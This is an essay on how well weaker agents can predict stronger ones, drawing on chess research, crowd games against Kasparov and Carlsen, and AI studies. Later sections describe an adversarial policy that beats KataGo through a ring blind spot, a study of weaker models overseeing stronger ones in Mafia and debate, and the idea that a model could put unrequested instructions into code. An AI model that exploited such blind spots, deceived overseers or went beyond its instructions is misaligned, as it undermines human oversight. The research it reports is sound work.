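Experiments support both sides. Holding and Reynolds (1982) gave chess players semi-random positions, in which familiar chunks should be rare. Stronger players remembered these positions no better after a brief look, yet still chose better moves after a few minutes' thought. Schultetus and Charness (1999) repeated the test and also asked for recall at the end, when the stronger players did remember more. They took this as a sign that the stronger players had built new chunks while thinking. That is a reasonable reading, but it implies that much of the advantage came from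 a few minutes of analysis.

Both sides also cite a study of top grandmasters, who made 5.02 blunders per thousand moves in normal games and 6.85 in rapid games with a sixth of the time. Chabris and Hearst, who counted the blunders, thought the extra ones showed the value of search. Gobet and Charness thought it more natural to stress how few extra there were. Over a 40-move game, the average rises from 0.20 blunders to 0.27, about a third more but still small.

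Gobet has long defended a version of the pattern theory, but his data partly support Holding. Average search depth rose with rating. Rating accounted for 29.2 per cent of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 17.6 per cent after he controlled for how deeply and widely players searched. Search seems to explain some of the advantage, and something else, probably including pattern recognition, explains the rest.

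The Class A and B players in his study took longer than the Masters and still chose worse moves. More time can help weak players considerably at first. In an experiment by Calderwood and colleagues, Class B players chose worse moves with about 5 seconds per move than with 2 minutes, while masters did not. A novice who thinks longer can probably correct many misrankings, and can find omitted moves by checking every legal one. Thinking longer seems much less likely to correct a misdescription. But none of the players in these experiments had weeks to think or a group to work with.

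Patterns could also explain why a gradual curve may hide sudden changes. A player either knows a given pattern or does not, so whether a particular move comes to mind may be close to all-or-nothing. The average share of good moves that come to mind over many positions still rises smoothly as the player learns more patterns. Plans are more sensitive to missing patterns. If a plan depends on three unrelated patterns, a player who knows 90 per cent of the relevant patterns will know all three 73 per cent of the time, and one who knows half will know all three 13 per cent of the time.

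Experts sometimes play a familiar move and miss a better one, so looking for the best move can fail to predict what they will do. When Pertti Saariluoma gave strong chess players positions that they could win in more than one way, they tended to choose the familiar solution and miss a shorter, unusual one. A novice who found the shorter win and expected the experts to play it would usually have been wrong. Someone who had studied the familiar solutions would have predicted better.

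### Skill that belongs to particular openings

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) defines expertise as knowledge of a domain, acquired through experience or training, that reliably leads to better performance in it. In chess these domains can be small, because players usually specialise in a few openings, the standard sequences of first moves, and different openings lead to different kinds of position. Merim Bilalić and colleagues tested specialists on positions from their own openings and from openings they did not play. The players were better at both remembering positions and solving problems in their own openings, by about one standard deviation of skill, according to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011).

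One standard deviation is 200 rating points, so a grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would play like a master. By the Elo formula, her expected score against an opponent of her usual strength would fall from 0.50 to 0.24. A master rated 2300 who is trying to predict a grandmaster rated 2500 might be some 400 points behind in an opening that only the grandmaster has studied, and about level in one that only the master has studied. These estimates assume that the difference Bilalić measured carries over to whole games, and that both players' ratings reflect play in their own openings. But a single figure for the capability gap, such as the 200 points between their ratings, would clearly be too low for the first opening and too high for the second.

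Some of an expert's advantage is memorised knowledge. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 chess games from 2008, by players rated 1600 to 2399, with a program's record of published opening moves. Stronger players followed known sequences for longer, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. A novice who has never seen these moves will fail to predict many of them, but can look them up in a book or database without becoming a better player. Looking them up stops helping when one of the players leaves the known sequence, either from ignorance or to try a new idea prepared at home.

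## Crowds against a champion: Kasparov and Carlsen versus the World

The chess players in the psychologists' experiments worked alone, usually for minutes at a time. Weaker players can also pool their ideas, think for a day about each move and use computers. Two internet games show how well this can work. In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on moves against Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, and lost after 62 moves. In 2025, some 143,000 people played Magnus Carlsen, then also the highest-rated player, and drew. Hardly any of them could have lasted that long alone. The results by themselves don't show how well either crowd predicted its opponent, because a crowd can hold out against a stronger player without knowing what he will do next.

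### Kasparov against the World, 1999

Microsoft hosted the game on its MSN Gaming Zone website. Kasparov played White against the crowd, which Microsoft called the World Team. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), Kasparov's move appeared every other day at 3 p.m. New York time. Players voted by e-mail until 9 the next morning, and the move with the most votes appeared that afternoon. Kasparov then had about 12 hours to reply, and the World's official advisers had another 12 to study his move before the next vote opened.

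Microsoft worried that the voters would blunder early, as an internet crowd had in 1996, when Anatoly Karpov beat it easily. It therefore recruited four young advisers: Irina Krush (15), Elisabeth Pähtz (14), Étienne Bacrot (16) and Florin Felecan (19) (Marko and Haworth, 1999, *The Kasparov-World Match*). Each recommended a move before every vote, and there was also a public forum. Haworth and Karrer (2000), in *The Kasparov-World Game*, call this the first attempt by any group to form on the Web and solve shared problems against short deadlines.

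Krush, the US women's champion, soon became the centre of the effort. She kept a tree of variations and updated it with the forum's suggestions and refutations, which saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed case for the move she recommended. Her choice won every vote from move 10 to move 50. Grandmasters helped her too, including Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship in Las Vegas during the game. Another group spread computer analysis over many machines. The World therefore had a few excellent players and many average ones, and on most moves the voters mainly had to recognise good advice.

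The World's best moment came on move 10, when it played a queen move that Krush had found and that appeared in no recorded game. The move attacked two central pawns, and Kasparov could not save both. He later called it "a great move". Krush and Regan report that Daniel King, the match moderator, said Kasparov had underestimated it and even felt he was fighting for a draw, though Krush doubts that he ever had the worse position.

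Several later votes were very close. On move 26, Krush's recommendation won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14, against the advice of the other three advisers. On move 36, the World chose a king move by 37.69 per cent to 37.11, and Krush considered it the only move that did not lose.

By move 50, each side had promoted a pawn to a queen, and only seven pieces were left. The chess programs of 1999 handled this kind of position badly. Tablebases, which record perfect play for every position with a few pieces, covered at most five pieces, so forum members looked up the position with Black's two pawns removed. The result was a poor guide, since some positions were drawn with both pawns, lost with one and drawn with neither.

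On move 54, Krush and the forum recommended giving up a pawn. The World followed them, having learned over 40 moves to trust Krush when no other analyst agreed with her. Later tablebases show that this move lost and that two queen moves would have drawn. Bacrot had recommended one of those queen moves, and Felecan and Pähtz the other. Eight moves later, Kasparov announced a forced checkmate in 28 moves, which the program Deep Junior had found, and 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign.

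### What the World foresaw

The accounts of the game mention several of Kasparov's moves that the World's analysts had tried to anticipate.

| Move | What the analysts expected or studied | What Kasparov played |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The usual push of the queen's pawn | A bishop check that he rarely used |
| 10 | A knight retreat to c2, which Krush had publicly suggested | A retreat to e2, for which she had prepared her queen move |
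| 30 | A queen raid behind Black's king | An exchange of queens |
| 34 | A king move towards the centre | An offer to exchange bishops |
| 35 | A king move one square forward | A king move into the corner |
| 38 | A rook move that the forum feared | A pawn advance |

The record in the table is bad, but people write about the moves that surprised them. Krush had worked on the consequences of her queen move for over a week before she could play it, and the next few moves on both sides were forced. The World probably foresaw many moves like these that nobody thought worth recording, so the table can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate.

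Some of the misses also had little to do with Kasparov's greater skill. On move 3, he avoided his favourite opening because he expected to play a title match against Viswanathan Anand and did not want to reveal his preparation. He apologised to the advisers for the "unattractive" move he played instead. A stronger player than Kasparov who did not know his plans for the title match would presumably have guessed wrong too.

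Kasparov's skill matters more on move 35. The World had just put his king in check, and he had only five legal replies: three king moves and two ways of blocking. Anyone could have listed them, but the one he chose, moving the king to the corner, seemed pointless because from there it could neither help White's pawns forward nor hold Black's back. In *Kasparov Versus the World*, where Krush continues her account of the game, she explains that the move left the rook free to come in behind the pawns and kept the king off a square where a knight could later capture a bishop with check. She was so surprised that she wondered whether MSN had transmitted the move incorrectly.

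The move made all but one paragraph of the World's preparation useless. That paragraph came from an e-mail sent the day before by Kenneth Regan, who later built the model of how players of different ratings choose moves. Regan had considered the corner move and shown that Black's most natural plan against it would lose by force. Krush and her helpers worked through the night from his analysis. The World's mistake was a misranking, one of the ways a novice can fail, and one person among thousands had avoided it.

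Kasparov also failed to foresee some of the World's moves. Besides underestimating the queen move on move 10, he overlooked a pawn move on move 37 that let Black's knight cross the board to stop his pawns. He had apparently meant to play the rook move that the forum feared, but according to Krush, he then switched to what he called his "reserve" line. Krush thought the World could have drawn against the rook move, but later analysis found that the reply she recommended would have lost, so Kasparov seems to have missed a winning chance.

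He did this even though he could read much of what his opponents were planning. After the game, he shocked members of the forum by saying that he had followed their discussion. When the host of an MSNBC online chat on 27 October 1999 asked whether he had read their comments, he answered, "Of course I used it to my advantage". He had also joked, when he retreated his knight on move 10, that it had not gone where Krush expected, so he must have seen at least her published commentary. How much it helped him is unclear, since Krush, Regan and Khalifman exchanged some of the best analysis by private e-mail. But the World had to guess at his plans. The organisers of some later games put the crowd's forum behind a password so that the opponent could not read it.

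### Carlsen against the World, 2025

Chess.com hosted the second game, which began on 4 April 2025 and lasted about six and a half weeks. Anyone could join, and Michigan Public (2025) put the final number of opponents at about 143,000. Each side had 24 hours per move, according to AP's *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*. The game lasted 32 moves, an average of roughly 17 hours per turn. Carlsen played White in freestyle chess, also called Chess960, in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. That made memorised openings almost worthless, so nobody could spend a week preparing a surprise for move 10 as Krush had.

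Chess.com bans engine help and could hardly have checked 143,000 people voting from home, but the voting suggests that many of them obeyed. In the organisers' report, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, TarjeiJS describes a vote on move 5 in which 35 per cent of players chose a move that lost a piece and that any engine would have rejected. It fell only 700 votes short of winning the vote.

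The World also had five coaches and a forum, which collected more than 30,000 comments. Players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 per move, so only around a ninth of those who had signed up by the end voted on a typical move. Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win clearly.

After surviving move 5, the World drew largely because of a pawn move on move 12 that neither side understood at first. Carlsen was pleased with it, because he thought the World needed to stop him from advancing his pawn on the edge of the board. Dane Mattson, one of the World's coaches, recalled that his own team felt "demoralized" by the move. Three moves later, Carlsen realised he had missed a follow-up that made the position equal. He said the World gave him no further chances. It forced a draw on move 32 by repeating the position three times.

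According to Mattson, the forum then became more organised. Members tried to identify moves that might defeat the team, list Carlsen's reasonable options and agree on a reply to each. They asked, "How will he win if we don't collapse?" Even then, they wrongly expected him to grind them down slowly in an endgame, as he is famous for doing, and were relieved when he captured a pawn instead.

### Holding a stronger player without predicting him

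The 1999 crowd seems to have had better ideas than the 2025 crowd, but it lost to Kasparov, while the 2025 crowd drew with Carlsen. The 1999 crowd found a new opening move that Kasparov admired, had a future world champion among its helpers and could use engines freely. The 2025 crowd almost gave away a piece on move 5 and didn't understand its own best move. The kind of position explains much of the difference in results. In 1999, the World repeatedly chose active, complicated lines, and the game came down to an ending in which one plausible pawn move lost. In 2025, it mostly exchanged pieces and kept to what Carlsen called "normal chess", where a player can have a poor idea of the opponent's plan for many moves and still be safe.

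To hold a position, you need an adequate answer to each dangerous move your opponent could make, but you don't need to know which one he will choose. The queen ending of 1999 is an extreme case. Computer analysis has since shown that Black could have drawn from move 50 without advancing either pawn and with the king never leaving a block of 16 squares in one corner. A defender with a complete tablebase could have held the draw by looking up a reply after each of Kasparov's moves, without predicting any of them. Someone who knew what Kasparov would play next but had no answer to it would have lost.

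The harm a surprise does depends on how many good answers are left after it. Foresight matters when the defence has to be ready beforehand, or when an earlier move rules it out. Kasparov said after the game that he could not have broken through if the World had retreated its bishop on move 34 instead of giving check. The World gave check without having studied Kasparov's reply in the corner. This made the defence harder and gave its analysts a sleepless night, but the World did not lose the game at that point.

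One draw also doesn't show that a crowd plays nearly as well as the champion. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points lower should score about 0.09 per game, which could mean a draw in every five or six games and no wins. The World's record against Karpov in 1996, Kasparov in 1999, Anand in 2024 and Carlsen in 2025 is three losses and a draw. The Anand game ended in checkmate on move 24, after a rook sacrifice (McShane, 2024). Half a point from four games corresponds to a gap of about 340 rating points. This estimate is very rough, because one more draw would have made it 190 and the games were played under different rules by different crowds. It also leaves out a draw that Carlsen made with the readers of a Norwegian newspaper in 2002, when he was 11.

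### What time and computers are worth

The World had a day for each move in both games, but so did the champion. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, compared games at different speeds, first among players of various strengths on an internet chess server and then in world championship matches. In both sets of games, differences in skill predicted the results less well as the time limit got shorter. If this trend continues to slower games, a day per move for both sides should slightly favour the stronger player. The World benefited instead from having many people think during that day.

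When only one side gets less time, we can roughly estimate how many rating points it loses. Van Harreveld and colleagues discuss exhibitions in which Kasparov played several strong opponents at once and performed about 100 points below his usual level. If he had six opponents, each thinking while he played the others, he would have had about a sixth of his normal time per move. That is log2 6, or about 2.6, halvings of his time, so he would have lost almost 40 points per halving.

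At the same rate, a player who went from three minutes per move to a full day would gain about 340 points, because a day is 480 times as long, or nearly nine doublings. This is probably too high, because nobody concentrates for 24 hours and a player who doesn't know what to look for gets less from the extra time. The rate also comes from one exceptional player, at times far shorter than a day. Even so, 340 points is only about a third of the gap between a club player rated 1700 and a grandmaster rated 2600.

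Computers can cover far more. In 1998, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a chess program during the games. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3. He thought the programs had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to establish that, and the Elo formula gives no finite gap for a 4–0 score, but a narrower gap makes sense because a tool that does the same job for both players removes the advantage one of them had from doing it better.

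In 2005, the website Playchess held a tournament that it also called freestyle, in which players could use any help and the pieces started in their normal places. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won. Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen just under 1400. In the final, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600, who also had computers, by 2.5 points to 1.5.

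Without computers, a player rated 1685 should score about 0.005 per game against one rated 2600, who is 915 points stronger, or 0.02 in a four-game match. The amateurs scored 2.5 out of 4, the expected score for a player rated about 90 points above the opponent. The computers and the way the amateurs used them therefore changed the gap by about 1,000 points. If their one win had been a loss, the change would have been about 825 points. The match was short, and American ratings differ slightly from international ones, so the true figure could easily be a few hundred points higher or lower. The figure also measures only how much more the amateurs gained from their computers than the grandmasters did from theirs.

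Most of the amateurs' strength must have come from the programs, since by 2003 Kasparov could only tie matches against commercial ones. But a program on its own was not enough. Two entries of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners say in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or where the programs agreed. They explored different lines separately and then compared the programs' evaluations, knowing which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge.

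They were much less successful at predicting their opponents. Dobrov's past games suggested that he would avoid one popular defence, but he played it. They also thought they were facing one person, and learned about his partner only after the match. In the decisive game, they expected a bishop move on move 19 that two of their engines rated highly, but Dobrov's team moved a pawn. One guess worked because they reasoned that a player who rarely used this defence would follow the best-known line unless something unusual made him stop and think. They chose the normal seventh move and got the reply they wanted. This guess relied on his habits and didn't need great chess strength. Their playing strength had risen by 1,000 points, but their ability to predict their opponents had improved much less.

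### An idea that nobody has

The options that come to mind differ between people even when they are equally skilled, so a crowd's combined list is longer than any member's. Suppose an idea occurs to one player in 1,000, independently of what the others think of. The chance that at least one person in a group of N has it is

1 − 0.999^N

or about 5 per cent for 50 people and over 99 per cent for 5,000. This is the crowd's real advantage over a single player with more time. But if no member has the idea, because none of them knows the pattern it depends on, the chance is zero whatever the size of the group.

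Somebody also has to persuade the others. Regan had analysed Kasparov's corner move a day early, and his e-mail reached Krush because he knew one of her helpers. On move 54, three of the four official advisers recommended a move that would have drawn, but the vote went against them. On move 35, nearly everyone missed the value of a knight reply that Kasparov later said would have led to a draw. Krush admits that it received little attention. The voters had no strong advocate to follow, and pooling their opinions could not produce one.

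People who learned from the same books and use the same programs also tend to miss the same things, as would many copies of a single program, so the chance of finding a rare idea is lower than the formula gives. A new tool can help a crowd more than extra members can. In the queen ending, another thousand volunteers looking up the same five-piece tablebases would have found the same misleading answers. Two weeks after the game, Peter Karrer wrote a program for that ending, and Krush and Regan used it to prove that the position on move 50 had been a draw.

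## Tic-tac-toe, counting games and Go: how the domain limits surprise

Peter Karrer's program could solve the queen ending of 1999 because so few pieces were left on the board. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a person to solve by hand. If rotations and reflections count as the same, only 765 positions can occur, and there are three first moves: a corner, an edge or the centre.

A person can learn a safe reply to each opening move in tic-tac-toe. If the opponent opens in a corner, the player takes the centre. If the opponent opens in the centre, the player takes a corner, and if the opponent opens on an edge, the centre is one of several safe replies. After that, the player completes a line if possible, blocks any line the opponent is about to complete, and never lets the opponent threaten two lines at once. For example, if the opponent has two opposite corners and the player has the centre,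 the player must take an edge, because taking a corner would force the opponent to block in the last corner, and that block would threaten two lines. This danger arises in few enough positions that a person can memorise them.

Someone who has learned the best move in every tic-tac-toe position never loses, and draws every game against a perfect player. Their expected score against that player is 0.5, so by the Elo formula the capability gap between them is zero.

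A perfect tic-tac-toe player can still be unpredictable. All nine first moves lead to a draw with correct play, so the player could pick one at random, and no forecast of that choice could average less than log2 9, or 3.2 bits, of log loss. A network trained to imitate 1100-rated chess players averaged 2.6 bits when it predicted the moves of Master players. By log loss, the random tic-tac-toe opening is harder to predict than a Master's chess move, but a wrong guess does no harm because the game is still a draw with correct play. The ceiling on skill limits how much harm a surprise can do but has little effect on how often surprises happen.

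### Counting to 21

In the counting game, two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a count that starts at zero, and whoever says 21 wins. You can find the winning strategy by working backwards. From 17, 18, 19 or 20, the player to move can reach 21 in one move. A player who brings the count to 16 therefore wins, because the opponent has to move to one of those four numbers. Whoever reaches 11 can reach 16 next, whoever reaches 6 can reach 11, and whoever reaches 1 can reach 6. The first player wins by saying 1 and then adding 5 − k whenever the opponent adds k.

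A perfect first player makes five moves, which bring the count to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Suppose a novice sees the count before each of these moves and tries to predict the move. The novice knows some of these target numbers and otherwise guesses at random among the four possible additions.

| Targets the novice knows | Moves guessed correctly, on average | Chance of guessing all five |
|---|---|---|
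| 21 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 16 and 21 | 55% | 1.6% |
| 11, 16 and 21 | 70% | 6% |
| 6, 11, 16 and 21 | 85% | 25% |
| 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 | 100% | 100% |

Each target takes one more step of backward reasoning. Each step adds 15 points to the novice's accuracy and makes the novice four times as likely to predict the whole game. A novice who works out the targets one at a time improves gradually, but one who notices after two or three of them that the targets are five apart jumps to the last row.

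The perfect player is predictable only when it has a winning move. If it goes second against another perfect player, it always faces a count of 1, 6, 11 or 16, from which every move loses. It may then add any number from 1 to 4, so even someone who knows the whole strategy will guess its move correctly only a quarter of the time. As in tic-tac-toe, these wrong guesses don't affect the outcome.

### How general ability turns into skill at one game

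Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also used the counting game to test how skill in one domain depends on general ability, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They explained the rules to various language models, asked each to write a program that plays the game, and had the programs play one another. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The models in their experiments had ratings from 1103 to 1377.

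Skill at the game was flat among the weakest models, rose through the middle of the range, and was flat again among the models that had found the winning strategy. Engels and colleagues describe this with a formula in three pieces, where g is a model's general rating and E(g) its rating at the particular game:

- E(g) = E1, if g is at or below a threshold g1
- E(g) = E1 + α × (g − g1), if g is between g1 and g2
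- E(g) = E2, if g is at or above g2

The slope α = (E2 − E1)/(g2 − g1) is the number of points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability.

To illustrate the effect on a capability gap with invented numbers, let g1 be 1150, g2 be 1300 and α be 2, and compare pairs of models 100 points apart in general ability. A model rated 1140 has no advantage over one rated 1040, so its expected score is 0.50. A model rated 1280 is 200 points better at the game than one rated 1180, so its expected score is 0.76. A model rated 1350 is only 100 points better at the game than one rated 1250, because its last 50 points of general ability add nothing, so its expected score is 0.64. A model rated 5000 would have the same expected score against the model rated 1250.

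A program lost automatically if it contained an error or took more than five seconds, so the flat stretch at the bottom may partly reflect whether a model could write working code. Some of the weaker models also did not fit the curve, and Engels and colleagues suspect that Arena ratings partly depend on what people like to read. They chose a straight line for the middle piece for simplicity.

They then turned to games with no known winning strategy. In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer among them. Each night the killer removes a player, and each day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. Skill in both roles rose roughly linearly with general ability, but more steeply for villagers than for the killer, so greater general ability helped models detect deception more than it helped them deceive.

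The difference between roles was larger in debate. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model judged them without access to the source material. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge's skill rose with its general ability, while the debaters' skill hardly changed. Engels and colleagues expected this, because each debater faces an opponent who can point out its errors. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth, neither role's skill changed much with general ability. With only 20 questions per set, small changes would be hard to detect.

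Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often the weaker side would beat an opponent 400 general points ahead if it could work up to that opponent through a chain of intermediate models. The estimate was 13.5 per cent for Mafia and 51.7 per cent for debate, though a debate judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The 400-point gap is wider than the gap between the weakest and strongest models they tested.

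These experiments measure winning, not how well one player can predict another's moves. They bear on prediction through the copying argument, by which a predictor's wrong guesses must together account for at least the gap in strength. Where the curve is flat, the gap is zero, so the argument puts no limit on how well the weaker agent can predict. Even a modest general advantage creates a gap where the curve is steep, so the weaker agent must make some wrong guesses that would hurt its play if it acted on them. A debater with a large general advantage and no advantage at debating may well use arguments that the judge didn't expect, but this evidence suggests they won't help it win.

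### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) puts the number of possible states at about 10^172, so neither people nor programs can work out perfect play. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and later programs are stronger. A human cannot predict such a program well, and for several years it was natural to assume that its surprising moves would all be good ones.

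Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, it could only place a stone or pass.

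Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules that computers use. They closed that loophole by hand, and the adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. So they trained a second adversary, with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The second adversary let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

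This adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

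The adversary is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, lists two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would certainly beat the novice. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, since the adversary's record alone would put it some 600 points above KataGo. Go is too broad a domain for stating a capability gap, because KataGo is far ahead of people in ordinary positions and behind them in positions with large rings.

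A weak player could win so often partly because it had an excellent predictor of its opponent. When the adversary looked ahead, it took KataGo's replies from a copy of KataGo's network, so it did not need to be good enough at Go to guess them. Vinge's principle covers only predictors without such help. The copy's predictions were imperfect because it answered without searching, but they were good enough. When Wang and colleagues played the adversary against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it still predicted KataGo's moves and won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of games respectively.

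People can use the same weakness without a copy of the network. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. According to the Financial Times, he ranks one level below the top amateurs. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. He also won after giving a KataGo program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He needed to predict only that the program would not defend its ring in time, and knowing one fact about KataGo helped him do that more than being almost as strong as KataGo would have.

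### Why nobody saw it, and why repairs have failed

Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for analysis since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Large rings are rare in games between people, but *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and little in that training encouraged it to create them.

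David Wu, who developed KataGo, suggested why the network miscounts in ring-shaped groups in a comment on the online post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A group of stones is safe from capture while it has empty points next to it. The network probably learned to count those points by passing information from each stone to its neighbours, which works in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. In a ring, the information presumably comes back round and makes the count wrong. Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the general idea that the error comes from the type of network combined with the scarcity of examples.

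KataGo's developers began repairs in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other repairs. The first alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind most language models. The table's figure for the ring attack on the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project.

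| Program under attack | Attack | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
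| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a new adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the weakness to the type of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may stop exploring. After the repairs, attacks did require more resources, and extra search often made them less effective.

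After 2022, a person could have forecast most of these attacks in outline, because all but one relied on a ring. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between rings are subtle to humans and barely affect how hard they are to defend against. Yet the versions of KataGo trained on some rings kept losing to slightly different ones. The exception, which nobody who had studied only rings would have expected, was an attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

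Wu now describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", according to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*. Adam Gleave, who led the research, has settled on "typically superhuman". A predictor can fail to foresee either the good moves or the blunders of a program like this. A surprising move by a strong player usually suggests that your position is worse than you thought, but that inference fails if the move is a blunder. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Language models also have uneven abilities, though theirs vary across whole kinds of task.

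### Making the board smaller

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18.5 points. He seems to have used ordinary play. The result surprised many people. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had said a single win would be a success, and some analysts had thought even six stones might be needed. After ten years of games against such programs, people were still unsure how large the gap was.

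Shin lost the opening game after KataGo played an unfamiliar move near a corner and he later miscalculated (International Business Times, *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*). In the next game, he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board within minutes. One deviation from so intricate a sequence can badly damage a player's position (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*), but Shin made no errors. This made the domain smaller, and so less rich, which left KataGo less room for surprises in the rest of the game.

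His two wins also show how small a superhuman advantage can be per move. He began the second game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5, so KataGo gained about 14 points over his 145 moves, or a tenth of a point per move. He won the third game by 11.5, losing about 0.06 of a point per move. These are his average losses from playing his own moves instead of KataGo's, though a few moves may account for most of them.

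Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it takes no desperate risks when it is behind. A human in that position might set a trap, but a player that expects perfect replies has no reason to. Shin said he was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and he called winning an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

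### Options outside the game

All these limits assume that players can only make moves in the game. In the real world, a player could also annoy the opponent, bribe a referee or switch pieces while nobody is looking. Some writers on AI conclude that almost all real-world domains are rich, as far as anyone can tell, because most things are connected to many others. One version of the claim is that any superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as those of a program that only answers whether statements are provable. That figure is more specific than "almost all", but it isn't based on any measurement.

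People do use such options. Kasparov read the World's forum in 1999, which gave him information he could not have gotten by analyzing the board. Pelrine prepared for KataGo by studying the games of another program, and Shin studied KataGo for months.

The claim holds only for agents that can use options outside the game. KataGo plays better with ten million visits per move but, like an ordinary chess engine, it still can't do anything outside the game, such as bribe a referee.

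The game's rules are a weaker guide to what an agent with broader abilities will do. In the counting game, a program reads the moves so far and prints a number from 1 to 4, but the language model that wrote it could have put any instructions into the code. Engels and colleagues told the models to print one number and nothing else, and not to call the commands that end a program early. The rules specify what the program should do, but a person has to read the code to know what it will do.

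## The uneven abilities of today's AI systems and which ones matter for strategy

In the autumn of 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that specialists had not solved, while teams of them lost most of their attempts at a video game that human teams usually won. When a system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others, the capability gap between it and a human predictor has no single size. The predictor has to ask which of the system's abilities exceed people's and what an agent could do with each of them.

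### Strong and weak results in late 2026

The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #189* (2026) that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October, after an average of three hours of heavy computation on each. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, while working with the company's model Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, adds that a proof of a more general version, made without AI, appeared the same day. Both proofs remain claims until other mathematicians have checked them.

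thezvi's *AI #190* reports that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete working attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty. People presumably chose the target and steered the work, so this result shows what people can do with a model, which may be more than the model can do alone.

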